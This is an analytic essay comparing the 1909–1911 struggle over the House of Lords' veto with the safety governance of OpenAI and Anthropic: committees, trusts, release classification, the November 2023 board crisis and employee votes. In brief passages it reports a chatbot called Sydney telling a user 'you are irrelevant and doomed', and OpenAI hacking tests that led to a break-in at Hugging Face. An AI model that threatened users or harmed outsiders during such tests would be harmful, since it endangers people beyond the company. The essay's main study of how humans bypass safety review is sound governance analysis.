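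Delaware's corporation law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets a board delegate some of its authority to a committee of directors by passing a resolution. The board can later pass another resolution to change the committee's members, narrow its task or dissolve it, unless the charter, the bylaws or a contract prevents this. If Anthropic's safety and risk committee tried to stop a release, the full board could take back the decision at its next meeting.

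Directors cannot change the shareholder rights in a company's charter by themselves. They must propose an amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class must also approve it in a separate vote, so the owner of a class with only one share can block the change alone. Anthropic's trust owns such a share. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents this share as the company's main addition to the public benefit corporation. According to loops, the charter that applied shortly before the share sale allowed this share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. The Lords were in a similar position before 1911, since Parliament could not lawfully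 end their veto without their votes.

A right written into a company's charter can still be overridden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders would also find it difficult to defend the trust because, as Sharma explains, they need at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year and throughout the lawsuit to enforce the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can enforce it separately, but the last two might be the ones trying to get around it.

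The trust's most secure right at Anthropic is its power to elect directors, which the charter protects. The right that can stop a release, its approval of certain Risk Reports, comes from a policy that the board can change, so an opponent of the trust could remove it without changing the charter. The trust could respond by replacing the directors responsible, but that might come too late for the model in dispute.

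OpenAI's committee is vulnerable in a different way, because the Foundation's directors could dissolve it and most of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The Group's board cannot dissolve the committee itself, since it belongs to the Foundation. The committee's approval right is vulnerable too, because nearly the same people control both parties to the contract that grants it. The main obstacle to removing either is the California Attorney General's memorandum, which ends only if OpenAI and the Attorney General agree in writing. Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so OpenAI cannot simply withdraw from it, as a signatory could from the White House accord.

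However, the memorandum as a whole is harder to undo than the committee's power within it. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. The memorandum sets no period for this notice, whereas he gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to change the company's mission or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

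If the Foundation tried to abolish the committee's power to halt a release, California could argue in court that OpenAI had promised the committee would keep it. OpenAI could reply that a duty to give notice of changes makes sense only if some changes are allowed. The outcome would depend on whether the attorney general at the time wanted to bring the case, and on how a judge ruled. The power would be better protected against abolition if it were a charter right attached to a share owned by an independent body, because that body could refuse the change itself.

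## Deciding what a veto covers

A safety body can keep all its formal powers and still be unable to stop a model if someone else decides that the body doesn't review that kind of release. Lloyd George used classification in this way to get land valuation past the Lords in 1909. Two years later, the Parliament Act gave classification legal force by limiting the Lords to a one-month delay on any bill classed as a money bill.

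### Land valuation and tacking

The Lords had blocked land valuation bills in 1907 and 1908. McLean and Nou quote a memorandum in which Lloyd George told the cabinet that the Lords would stop any separate valuation bill for as long as that Parliament lasted. He wrote that the "only possible chance" of getting a valuation was to put it in a finance bill, which the Lords by convention let through.

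Lloyd George also had to satisfy the Speaker, who presides over the Commons and rules on its procedure. The Clerk, the chief official of the Commons, confirmed to him that the Speaker would probably refuse to allow land valuation in a finance bill unless it helped to raise revenue in the same year. The budget therefore combined the valuation with land taxes meant to bring in £500,000 in their first year, about 3% of the extra revenue the government needed.

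Opponents called this tacking, which means attaching a disputed measure to a finance bill so that the upper house cannot easily refuse it. Walter Long, a former Unionist minister, made the charge in a letter to The Times announcing the Budget Protest League. He thought it unconstitutional to pass "under cover of a Finance Bill" proposals much like those the Lords had rejected the year before. The Liberals replied that they could not tax land values without first valuing the land.

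Lloyd George's memorandum gives some support to both sides. He listed the valuation as his first object and the revenue as his second, so Long was largely right about the motive. But the new duties depended on a valuation, so the Liberals were right about the contents of the bill. Whether the budget involved tacking depends on whether it is judged by its motive or its contents, and the Speaker judged it by its contents.

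This route later caused the government problems. McLean and Nou argue that the threat of a veto forced ministers to write an impracticable budget, with taxes that had to start before anyone had a reliable way to value land separately from the buildings on it. The valuation was still incomplete in 1914. By then a court ruling had crippled the undeveloped land duty, the most productive of the land taxes, and by 1920 Parliament had repealed them all. An AI developer could also make a release worse by shaping it to avoid a review. For example, if previews are exempt, it might launch a model early as a "preview", before better safeguards are ready.

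### The Speaker's certificate

Section 1 of the Parliament Act 1911 defines a money bill as one that, in the Speaker's opinion, contains only provisions on national taxation, public spending, public borrowing, the handling and auditing of public money, and minor matters incidental to these. Local taxes and loans do not count.

If the Commons send a money bill to the Lords at least a month before the parliamentary session ends, the Lords have one month to pass it unamended. If they don't, it goes to the Crown for assent without their agreement, unless the Commons decide otherwise. According to *Money Bills*, guidance by the lawyers who draft the government's bills, no bill had become law this way by February 2024. The peers normally deal with a money bill in a single day and propose no amendments, although they still can, and the Commons have occasionally accepted some. When the Lords lost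 their veto over these bills, they also largely stopped examining them. A safety body at an AI developer could likewise largely stop examining releases exempt from its veto if it spends its limited time on the models it can stop.

The Speaker certifies on the bill itself that it is a money bill. Before signing the certificate, the Speaker must consult two senior members of the Commons if practicable, in practice one from each main party. The Commons added this duty to the Act in place of an amendment from the Lords. The Speaker gives no reasons and need not follow earlier decisions. Under section 3, the certificate is conclusive and no court may question it. Ministers have no say in the decision, as UK Parliament explains in a note on the Commons' financial powers.

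The government said in 1911 that it only wanted to restore the convention that the Lords had broken in 1909, but its definition of a money bill probably also covered some bills that the convention had left the Lords free to reject. A company that writes down an informal understanding about which minor releases are exempt from its safety body's veto could widen the exemption in the same way, especially just after the safety body has lost a dispute.

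The word "only" in the definition discourages tacking, the practice of protecting a disputed measure by adding it to a finance bill. Ministers could do this before 1911. Under the Act, including a measure on any other subject prevents the whole bill from being certified, so ministers who want the one-month limit have a reason to leave such measures out. In 1912, for example, the government was willing to accept an amendment to its finance bill if the bill could still be certified. The Speaker declined to rule in advance but offered private help.

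An AI developer could use the same rule for updates. It might exempt updates that only fix faults, and require a full review of any update that also gives the model a new ability. Without such a rule, a team could add a new ability to a routine update and call the whole package maintenance.

However, the definition does not stop ministers from using a tax for purposes other than raising revenue. In 1921 the Speaker certified a bill that used import duties to protect British industries. Long's complaint about motive would therefore matter little under the Act. The test for spending bills is stricter, because the main purpose of the spending must be financial. The Speaker did not certify the bill that introduced family allowances in the 1940s, since its main purpose was social.

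This test produced an odd result in 2010, when the government introduced a bill to end two savings schemes and a grant for pregnant women. The Acts that created them had not been money bills, so the Lords could have delayed them. But the Speaker certified the 2010 bill as a money bill because its purpose was to reduce public spending, so the Lords could do almost nothing about it. An AI developer would have a similar gap if it reviewed a model's safeguards before release but treated their later removal as a way to cut costs.

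The peers also objected to the timing. The Speaker certifies a bill only after the Commons have finished with it. Critics had warned in 1911 that members might complete their debates without knowing how the Speaker would classify the bill. Baroness Royall, who led the opposition peers, said in the debate of November 2010 that they used to learn of a certificate earlier (Parallel Parliament, *Business of the House Debate*, 2010). The Commons now publish an informal indication in advance. One advantage of deciding late is that nobody can add anything to the bill after the Speaker has judged it.

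### Whether the 1909 budget would have qualified

Most of the People's Budget consisted of taxes and would clearly have met the definition. The doubt concerns the valuation provisions and, to a lesser extent, the licensing provisions. Winston Churchill, then a minister, seems to have intended "regulation of taxation" to cover every aspect of running a tax, which could include valuing land. Later practice gives this reading some support. In 1976 the Speaker certified a finance bill that let tax inspectors demand information and search premises. Some peers complained of tacking, but a Lords committee did not uphold the complaint.

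On the other hand, valuing all the country's land was a very large undertaking to treat as a minor addition to taxes that would raise so little. James Lowther, who was Speaker throughout the crisis, soon showed that he would read the definition strictly. In December 1911, four months after the Act became law, a member asked him about that year's finance bill, which had gone to the Lords without a certificate. He replied that the bill was "not a Money Bill within the meaning of the Parliament Act" (Hansard, 1911).

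Lowther might well have said the same of the much more ambitious bill of 1909. The Lords could then have delayed it, as the Act allowed them to do with other bills, so the Act might not have protected the budget that led to it.

Finance bills have often failed to qualify since then. A minister told the Lords in 1988 that the Speaker had certified 14 of them since the 1967–68 session and left nine uncertified (Hansard, 1988). The government's drafters say that finance bills are "often, but not always" certified. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, says that most do not qualify because they include matters such as tax administration. The 1988 figures fit the drafters' description better, although practice may have changed since. The peers have not used the lack of a certificate to block a budget. They still follow the convention they broke in 1909 and let through the tax provisions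 of uncertified finance bills, which the Act does not fully cover.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main investor and commercial partner, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. The companies set up its procedures in 2021. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), they agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", meaning its use in other products. Two reported disputes concern launches that did not go through this board.

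The first took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Microsoft tested the model in India without the board's approval, according to Windows Central, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test.

Some users in India had already encountered a Microsoft chatbot by then. Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested the chatbot there, according to Semafor. On 23 November 2022, probably during the same test, a user reported on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of its new Bing chatbot.

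It is unclear whether anyone at Microsoft decided that a limited test did not count as a first release, or the company went ahead without settling the question. On an ordinary reading, a test on members of the public is a release to those people. Microsoft later told the British government that the two companies had used their review process for GPT-4. That is compatible with the reports about India, since a review before the main launch could still have come too late for people who had already used the model.

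The second dispute was whether a new version of a reviewed model needed its own review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in a lawsuit against the company and Altman by Elon Musk, an early funder. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati said Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". According to a Reuters report quoted by the website Lenz, she checked with a colleague named Jason, whose account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

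The model seems to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's side paid to testify, said directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

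Murati spoke under oath and from direct knowledge, but she now runs a competing AI company, as does Musk. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict was not a ruling on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review.

If Murati's account is right, the legal department was supposed to classify the model, but the chief executive was the one who reported its decision. Hagey describes a similar problem with three disputed additions to GPT-4. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved all three, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. A prime minister could hardly mislead the Lords like this about a money bill, because the bill comes with the Speaker's signed certificate. An AI developer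 could copy this safeguard with almost no effort by refusing to launch any model without a signed document from the person who reviewed or exempted it.

### Updates, limited tests and internal use

Current policies cover some of these cases, but often in terms that someone at the company has to interpret. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to an update of an existing model if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It also applies to agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance, and to changes in how the company offers a model if they are large enough that the earlier assessment no longer fits. These conditions are sensible, but the company can discover an unexpected gain only by testing the update, which it may already have classed as too small to test.

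Anthropic's rule on separate risk analyses compares a new model with models already analysed, not with the last release. A series of small updates should therefore eventually trigger an analysis, but someone at the company has to judge when their combined gain has become significant.

Google DeepMind's safety case requirement applies to general availability, so it seems to allow a limited test beforehand, like the one Microsoft ran in India.

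California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, leaves similar room. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, and a developer might argue that a public trial is evaluation. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they do not need the state's approval before using a model internally. Internal use can harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

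Microsoft also classifies by how people will use a system, which avoids some arguments about the size of a release. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses", those that could significantly affect people's safety, rights or opportunities in life. The office also defines and periodically updates a separate class of restricted uses, so the reviewers control part of the classification. But a product team presumably still has to recognise a use as sensitive before reporting it.

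### Who should classify releases

A product team or chief executive who wants to launch a model is badly placed to decide whether it needs a review. They know the product well and can decide quickly, which matters for a company that makes many small changes. But a delay hurts them, while a wrongly skipped review may have no visible consequences for months. Even an honest manager will therefore tend to skip the review in doubtful cases. Over time more launches will be treated as exempt, and the safety body may not know what it has missed.

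Giving the decision to the safety body would solve this problem but create another. If the Lords had been allowed to decide which bills were money bills, their Unionist majority could have refused the label to any budget it disliked, and the dispute of 1909 could have continued as a dispute over classification. If a safety body classed every bug fix as a major release, the directors would also have a good reason to weaken it.

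The Commons choose the Speaker from among their own members, so the office is not neutral between the houses, but it is separate from the ministers who want the bill. The uncertified finance bills are evidence that this separation has some effect. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a refusal has done ministers little harm as long as the peers let finance bills through anyway. Whoever does the classifying at a company would face much more pressure before the launch of a flagship model, when requiring a review could delay revenue and help a rival.

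The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be an officer whom the chief executive cannot appoint or dismiss and whose pay does not depend on launches. The OpenAI Foundation could appoint one, but its directors overlap so heavily with the company's that the safety committee's chair might be a better choice. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint someone more independent than the Responsible Scaling Officer, if the company gave it that power.

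The rule for doubtful cases matters as much as who decides them. A bill takes the ordinary route through the Lords unless the Speaker certifies it as a money bill, which opens the fast route. A company could likewise treat every external test, update and new internal use as reviewable until the classifier signs an exemption. To keep this workable, the classifier could exempt whole categories of routine changes in advance, provided teams still reported each change and the safety body could call in any of them for review.

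Copying the finality of the Speaker's certificate would be more dangerous. Parliament made the certificate final to keep the courts out of its disputes, and a mistake deprives the Lords of a chance to delay a tax or spending bill that a later Parliament can repeal. But mistakenly exempting an AI model from the veto could let through a danger that nobody can undo, particularly if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to copy. Whoever decides on exemptions should therefore record their reasons and reopen the decision if tests or early users reveal abilities they had not considered.

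## Taking a deadlock to a vote: the 1910 elections, shareholders and employees

When two bodies can block each other, one way to break the deadlock is to ask a larger group to vote. The Lords forced a general election by rejecting the budget in 1909, and the government called another a year later over the Lords' veto. A company has no electorate of this kind, but shareholders and staff sometimes serve as one.

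### The two elections

The Lords wanted the country's judgment on the budget, but the Liberals also campaigned against the Lords' power. In October 1909 Lloyd George had asked an audience in Newcastle whether "500 men, ordinary men chosen accidentally from among the unemployed" should override millions of working people, as McLean recounts. During the campaign Asquith said the Liberals would not take office again without safeguards against the Lords. The Unionists offered tariffs as another way to raise money. As Rosebery had warned, voters had to judge the budget and the Lords with a single vote.

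Voting lasted from 15 January to 10 February 1910. The Liberals lost 123 of the 397 seats they had won in 1906 (McLean's count for that year is slightly higher) and finished two seats ahead of the Unionists. Almost all their losses were in England, where they fell to 188 seats. A majority required 336 seats, so the Liberals now depended on Labour and the Irish Party.

| | January 1910 | December 1910 |
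|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 274 seats, 43.5% of the vote | 271 seats, 44.2% |
| Unionists | 272 seats, 46.8% | 272 seats, 46.6% |
| Irish Party | 71 seats, 1.2% | 74 seats, 1.9% |
| Labour | 40 seats, 7.0% | 42 seats, 6.4% |
| Others | 13 seats, 1.5% | 11 seats, 0.9% |
| Turnout | 86.8% | 81.6% |

(Some counts give the Liberals 272 seats in December. The Irish Party's share of the vote is low partly because many of its candidates had no opponent.)

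The January election settled the budget, though only after three months of bargaining. The Lords had still not agreed to give up their veto, and the king would not create peers to outvote them until the Liberals had won a second election.

The December election was more narrowly about the Parliament Bill, which the government had introduced in April, so voters could find out what they were being asked to support. Lansdowne offered a Unionist alternative in which the two houses would settle most disputes in a joint sitting and a referendum would decide the most serious ones. Balfour promised a referendum on tariffs, which would have let people vote Unionist without voting for higher food prices.

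The second election barely changed the result. In England the Liberals lost 16 seats to the Conservatives and took 16 from them. Turnout fell by five percentage points, and the parties put up 1,191 candidates, down from 1,315 in January. The election did not strengthen the government in the Commons, but it met the king's condition and made the January result harder to dismiss as an accident.

### The Irish Party's price

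The Irish Party, led by John Redmond, disliked the budget because it raised the duty on spirits. The party's main aim was home rule, or self-government for Ireland within the United Kingdom. The Lords had rejected the last home rule bill in 1893 and would certainly have rejected another, so Redmond needed to end their veto.

Redmond was in a strong bargaining position. The Liberals and Labour together had 314 votes and the Unionists had 272, so the budget could still have passed if the Irish Party had abstained. If its 71 members had voted with the Unionists, the government would have lost by about 343 to 314. But that would have helped the party most opposed to home rule, so carrying out the threat would have hurt Redmond too. McLean thinks that by 1912 the Irish Party had "nowhere else to go", and this was already partly true in 1910.

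Redmond would not support the budget until the government committed to dealing with the Lords, a position that became known as "no veto, no budget". Like many others, he had taken Asquith's campaign promise to mean that the king had already agreed to create peers. In February Asquith told the Commons that he had no such guarantee, and for several weeks it was unclear whether the government would survive.

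Redmond also wanted a lower duty on whiskey, which the cabinet refused. He got what he needed on 14 April, when the Commons passed three resolutions that became the basis of the Parliament Bill. Asquith then announced that if the Lords rejected the resolutions, ministers would ask the Crown to act. If the Crown declined, they would resign or call an election, but they would call one only on terms that would allow the result to become law. On 27 April the Commons passed the budget by a majority of 93, and the next day the Lords let it through without a formal vote.

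The Lords had little choice but to pass the budget. They had justified rejecting it by saying that the country should decide, and the country had returned a Commons with a majority for it. A second refusal would have made that argument look dishonest just before they had to defend their veto. But the majority existed only because Redmond's party, which disliked the budget, had traded its votes for a promise to limit that veto, and the promise still stood after the budget passed.

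The same could happen to a safety body that backed down over one model. Suppose a chief executive needed the votes of a group of directors to override the body's refusal, and the directors asked for a permanent change to its powers in return. If the body then withdrew its refusal, it would be too late to save those powers.

### The dispute over the mandate

The Liberals and their allies argued that the voters had now backed them twice on the Lords. Unionists replied that the Liberals had lost their majority and had won fewer votes than the Unionists in both elections. They also said that the government was doing Redmond's bidding, and that nobody had voted for home rule, the first major measure likely to pass once the Lords lost their veto.

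The complaint about votes is weak, since Labour also wanted to end the veto, and together with the Liberals it won just over half the vote in both elections. The complaint about Redmond is also fairly weak, because even without any Irish nationalists, the Liberals and Labour would have outnumbered the Unionists by 42 in January and 41 in December. McLean finds the Unionist position contradictory, because Unionists insisted that Ireland must stay in the United Kingdom but did not want Irish nationalists to count in measuring the will of the whole country. He adds that nobody had treated the Unionists' own exaggerated majorities of 1895 and 1900 as a reason to resist their governments.

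McLean counts three election victories for the Liberals and their allies, but the 1906 election is weak evidence about the veto because it was mainly about other things. The January 1910 election is better evidence, though the budget and tariffs were also at issue. The December 1910 election is the best evidence, since the Parliament Bill was public and the Lords' powers were the main issue. Even then, people could not vote on the bill separately from choosing a government.

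The Unionists had a stronger argument about home rule. People who voted to end the veto because the Lords had blocked a budget were also, whether they meant to or not, making it possible to pass every other bill the Lords would have blocked, including home rule. Similarly, staff or shareholders at an AI developer might vote to remove a safety veto because they thought one refusal was unreasonable, and so also remove it for later, more dangerous models.

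### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the whole organisation, including the commercial company. The directors chose new directors themselves and could dismiss the chief executive. They owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, and the company warned investors that the mission came before profit. Neither investors nor staff had a vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

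Of the six directors, Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. The board gave no examples of Altman's alleged lack of candour, even when staff asked for them over the weekend. The directors named Mira Murati as interim chief executive and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

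Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. On the same day, 20 November, OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter. They told the directors to reinstate both men, appoint two new independent directors and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 people signed at first, and soon more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed. Murati and Sutskever were among them, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

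Investors pushed in the same direction. Some looked into suing the board, although the warning about the mission would have made a lawsuit hard to win. The employees had money at stake too. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Late on 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and a new board took over, chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who stayed. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

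The letter had no legal force, but it worked because the directors needed the people who signed it. In McLean and Nou's terms, the staff had become a partisan veto player. More than nine in ten signed, so they were clearly united, but when a letter circulates at work, colleagues can see who has not signed, and some of that unity may have come from social pressure. A secret ballot might have produced a smaller majority, though probably not a different result.

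According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That position is coherent if the alternative is a dangerous model. But destroying the company would not have stopped its work, because Microsoft's offer meant that most of the staff could have continued it there, where the board had no authority. The Lords never faced this problem, because a government could not escape their veto by moving elsewhere.

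OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

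This evidence is limited because the directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. However, Shear, whom the old board had chosen, had also said that a specific disagreement about safety was not the reason. Still, trust and safety were not wholly separate at OpenAI. For example, the false assurance that Toner discovered about additions to GPT-4 concerned safety reviews. Directors who cannot rely on such statements cannot oversee safety well, even if no particular model alarms them.

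It is hard to know how the staff would have reacted to a refusal based on test results. The board gave them almost nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. The Lords had at least argued their case in public for six days before they voted. A safety body that published evidence of a specific danger might split the staff, and the support of a substantial minority would be enough to make a threat of mass resignation less convincing.

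### Shareholders and investors

Company law has no equivalent of a general election for breaking a deadlock over a product. A Delaware court can appoint a custodian if a board is so divided that the business faces irreparable harm and the shareholders cannot end the division. More often, the shareholders would have to settle the matter by electing different directors, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic most shareholders lack the votes to do so.

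At OpenAI the Foundation alone chooses the company's directors, although it owns only 26% of the shares, according to Stokel-Walker. The owners of the other 74% cannot vote a director out. They could sell their shares or refuse to invest more, as investors could in 2023.

Anthropic's general shareholder vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders' special share is normally enough to decide all three. Lichtenberg describes one exception, which applies if a majority of the seven founders cannot agree on how to use that share. Its votes then follow the split among the ordinary Class A shares, and public investors could hold the balance of power, much as Redmond did after the January 1910 election. The founders would still influence the split, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares.

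Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside investors, have no general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in non-voting Class N shares. Investors can still have power without a vote, as Microsoft showed in 2023. Several of Anthropic's suppliers own part of the company and also have contracts that govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

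About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If a safety body delayed a flagship model, the company would lose revenue it could have used to pay these bills, and its suppliers would have reason to complain. But the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, so for a year or so it should be able to afford a delay without asking its suppliers for help. A director would find it hard to argue that the company had to release the model to pay its bills.

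### Anthropic's employee vote

Anthropic's arrangements for its share sale give employees a formal vote on only one board seat. The most detailed account is *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of a TechCrunch report on the October filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four directors, one of whom is the "designated" director. If the trust fills that seat, or removes the designated director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and put the decision to employees.

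Other sources support parts of this account. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, mentions an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats. The account also fits the limited voting rights of the Class E shares in Anthropic's filing. The employee vote seems to be new. In early October, loops found nothing in the charter then in force that let other shareholders override the trust.

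As 凤凰网 points out, the arrangement seems to turn the kind of power OpenAI's staff used in 2023 into a formal right. It should be less chaotic than a threat to resign, because employees can oppose the trust without leaving the company and the question is fixed in advance. But the vote is on a person rather than a model. If the trust tried to fill the seat with someone likely to oppose a release, employees would have to judge the candidate and the release with the same vote, much as voters in January 1910 had to judge the budget and the Lords together.

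In 1909 the holders of the veto forced the election, whereas at Anthropic the board's committee decides whether the employees vote. Under the reported terms, the trust has no matching right to appeal to employees when the board resists it.

The board's makeup gives some support to Mowshowitz's view that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust has a four-to-three majority only if all four of its directors side with it. If the designated director sided with the three directors the founders elect, the founders would have the majority. The trust could normally remove that director, but the committee could contest the removal and the employees could keep the director in place.

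The founders and employees might not need an ally in that seat. They could leave it empty by rejecting the trust's candidates, which would split the board three to three. Under the charter that loops described, the chief executive could break a tie. If that rule survived the share sale, a long vacancy would suit the founders, since the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of them.

However, the nominating committee would have to object first. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on it, according to KSL, but she would need enough of its other members to agree. A majority of employees would then have to vote against the trust, and the founders have no Class E votes of their own. The reported terms also don't let the founders or employees nominate a replacement, so the trust could presumably keep proposing people until one was acceptable. The trust can still choose its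 other three directors freely.

Mowshowitz's reading therefore holds for the one seat that decides who has a majority. Although founders and employees cannot give the trust orders, they can deny it a reliable majority, and a hostile majority of directors could then change the policy that gives the trust its say over certain Risk Reports. But if the employees backed the trust's candidate, the founders would find it much harder to describe that director as the choice of a few outsiders.

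### Who votes and who bears the risk

The table compares the groups that have decided such disputes, or could.

| Electorate | Who can vote | What they stand to gain | Are the people at risk included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British voters, 1910 | 7.7 million registered men, in a population of about 45 million | Pensions, lower taxes or tariffs, home rule | Partly. Landowners and many workers could vote, but women and the poorest men could not. |
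| OpenAI's staff, 2023 | About 770 employees, by signing a letter | Altman's return, their jobs and a profitable share sale | Only the staff themselves |
| Anthropic's general shareholders | Holders of Class A shares, outweighed by the founders | A higher share price | Only those who happen to own shares |
| Anthropic's employees | Staff other than the co-founders, on one board seat | Valuable shares and options, and a say in the company's mission | Only the staff themselves |

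The British electorate was narrow, but it included people on both sides of the dispute, among them landowners who would pay the new duties and many of the workers who hoped for a pension. Nearly all of an AI company's shareholders and employees gain if a model sells well. The people who could suffer if it proves dangerous are mostly outside the company, and often in other countries. Hugging Face, for example, had no vote on whether OpenAI should continue the hacking tests that led to the break-in.

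Some of the sums are very large. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, reported in his *Form 4*, a filing on trades by company insiders, that on 27 November 2026 he exercised options on 830,000 Anthropic shares at $1.299 each and sold the shares for at least $90 each. He made about $74 million before tax and still had options on over 11 million shares. His holdings are a poor guide to an ordinary engineer's, but he is an employee and not a co-founder, so he would presumably be among those asked to vote on the designated director.

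The founders have even more at stake. At the closing price on 20 November, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the financial motive but would still leave each of them with more than $4 billion.

Employees have some advantages in judging a safety dispute. They know the models better than any outside shareholder, and some joined because they were worried about the technology. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety. But their departure also suggests a weakness in a staff vote. The employees most troubled by a company's decisions are among the most likely to leave, and they lose their vote when they do. A cautious electorate could therefore become less cautious over time even if nobody changed their mind.

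Trustees without a financial stake are meant to protect people who have no vote in the company. If employees overruled them, the decision would pass to people who could gain a great deal from a release.

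## Changing who holds the veto: new peers and replacement directors

The December election gave the government no new power over the Lords, because nobody could dismiss a peer. But the king could create new peers, and a few hundred Liberal ones would have outvoted the Unionists. The Lords would have kept the same legal veto, but the new majority would not have used it against the government.

### The precedents of 1712 and 1832

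In December 1711 the Lords voted narrowly against the peace that Queen Anne's Tory ministers were negotiating with France. Her chief minister, the Earl of Oxford, advised her to create twelve new peers. She did so over the New Year, which gave the government a majority. Oxford's enemies later impeached him, and this advice was one of the charges.

In 1719 a Whig government tried to prevent a repetition with a bill that would have allowed only six new peerages, plus replacements for titles that died out. The Commons rejected it. If it had passed and remained in force, no later government could have overcome the Lords by adding members.

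The second precedent was a threat to create peers. In May 1832 the Lords obstructed a bill to reform elections to the Commons. The prime minister, Earl Grey, asked William IV for at least fifty new peers and resigned when the king refused. The Duke of Wellington tried to form a Tory government and failed, so the king had to recall Grey and promise him the peers in writing. Wellington and many other Tories stayed away from the final vote, the bill passed by 106 to 22, and the king did not have to create the peers.

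Anne's twelve new peers only had to overcome a majority of fewer than ten. Asquith faced 479 Unionists with 88 Liberals, so he would have needed about 390 new peers to win if everyone turned up.

### Two kings and a secret promise

In December 1909, before the first election, Edward VII's private secretary told Asquith's private secretary that the king would not feel justified in creating peers until after a second election. Bodleian Libraries' *100 years ago* describes Edward as hesitant to help without a mandate from the people. Asquith kept the condition to himself during the January campaign, which helps explain why Redmond misread his promise of safeguards.

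When Edward died in May 1910, the party leaders did not want to force the question on a new and inexperienced king. Four Liberals and four Unionists met in private from June to November to look for a compromise. Nobody from the Irish Party or Labour took part, although the government depended on their votes. Bercow says the talks made so much progress that Lloyd George and Churchill became interested in a coalition with the Conservatives. They failed because the Unionists wanted a referendum on any constitutional bill that the Lords had rejected twice, which would have given them another chance to stop home rule.

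On 16 November, six days after the talks ended, Asquith and Lord Crewe asked George V to promise that he would create enough peers to pass the Parliament Bill if the government won the coming election and the Lords still blocked it. Ministers were ready to resign if he refused. George agreed with great reluctance, and the ministers agreed to keep the promise secret unless they needed to use it.

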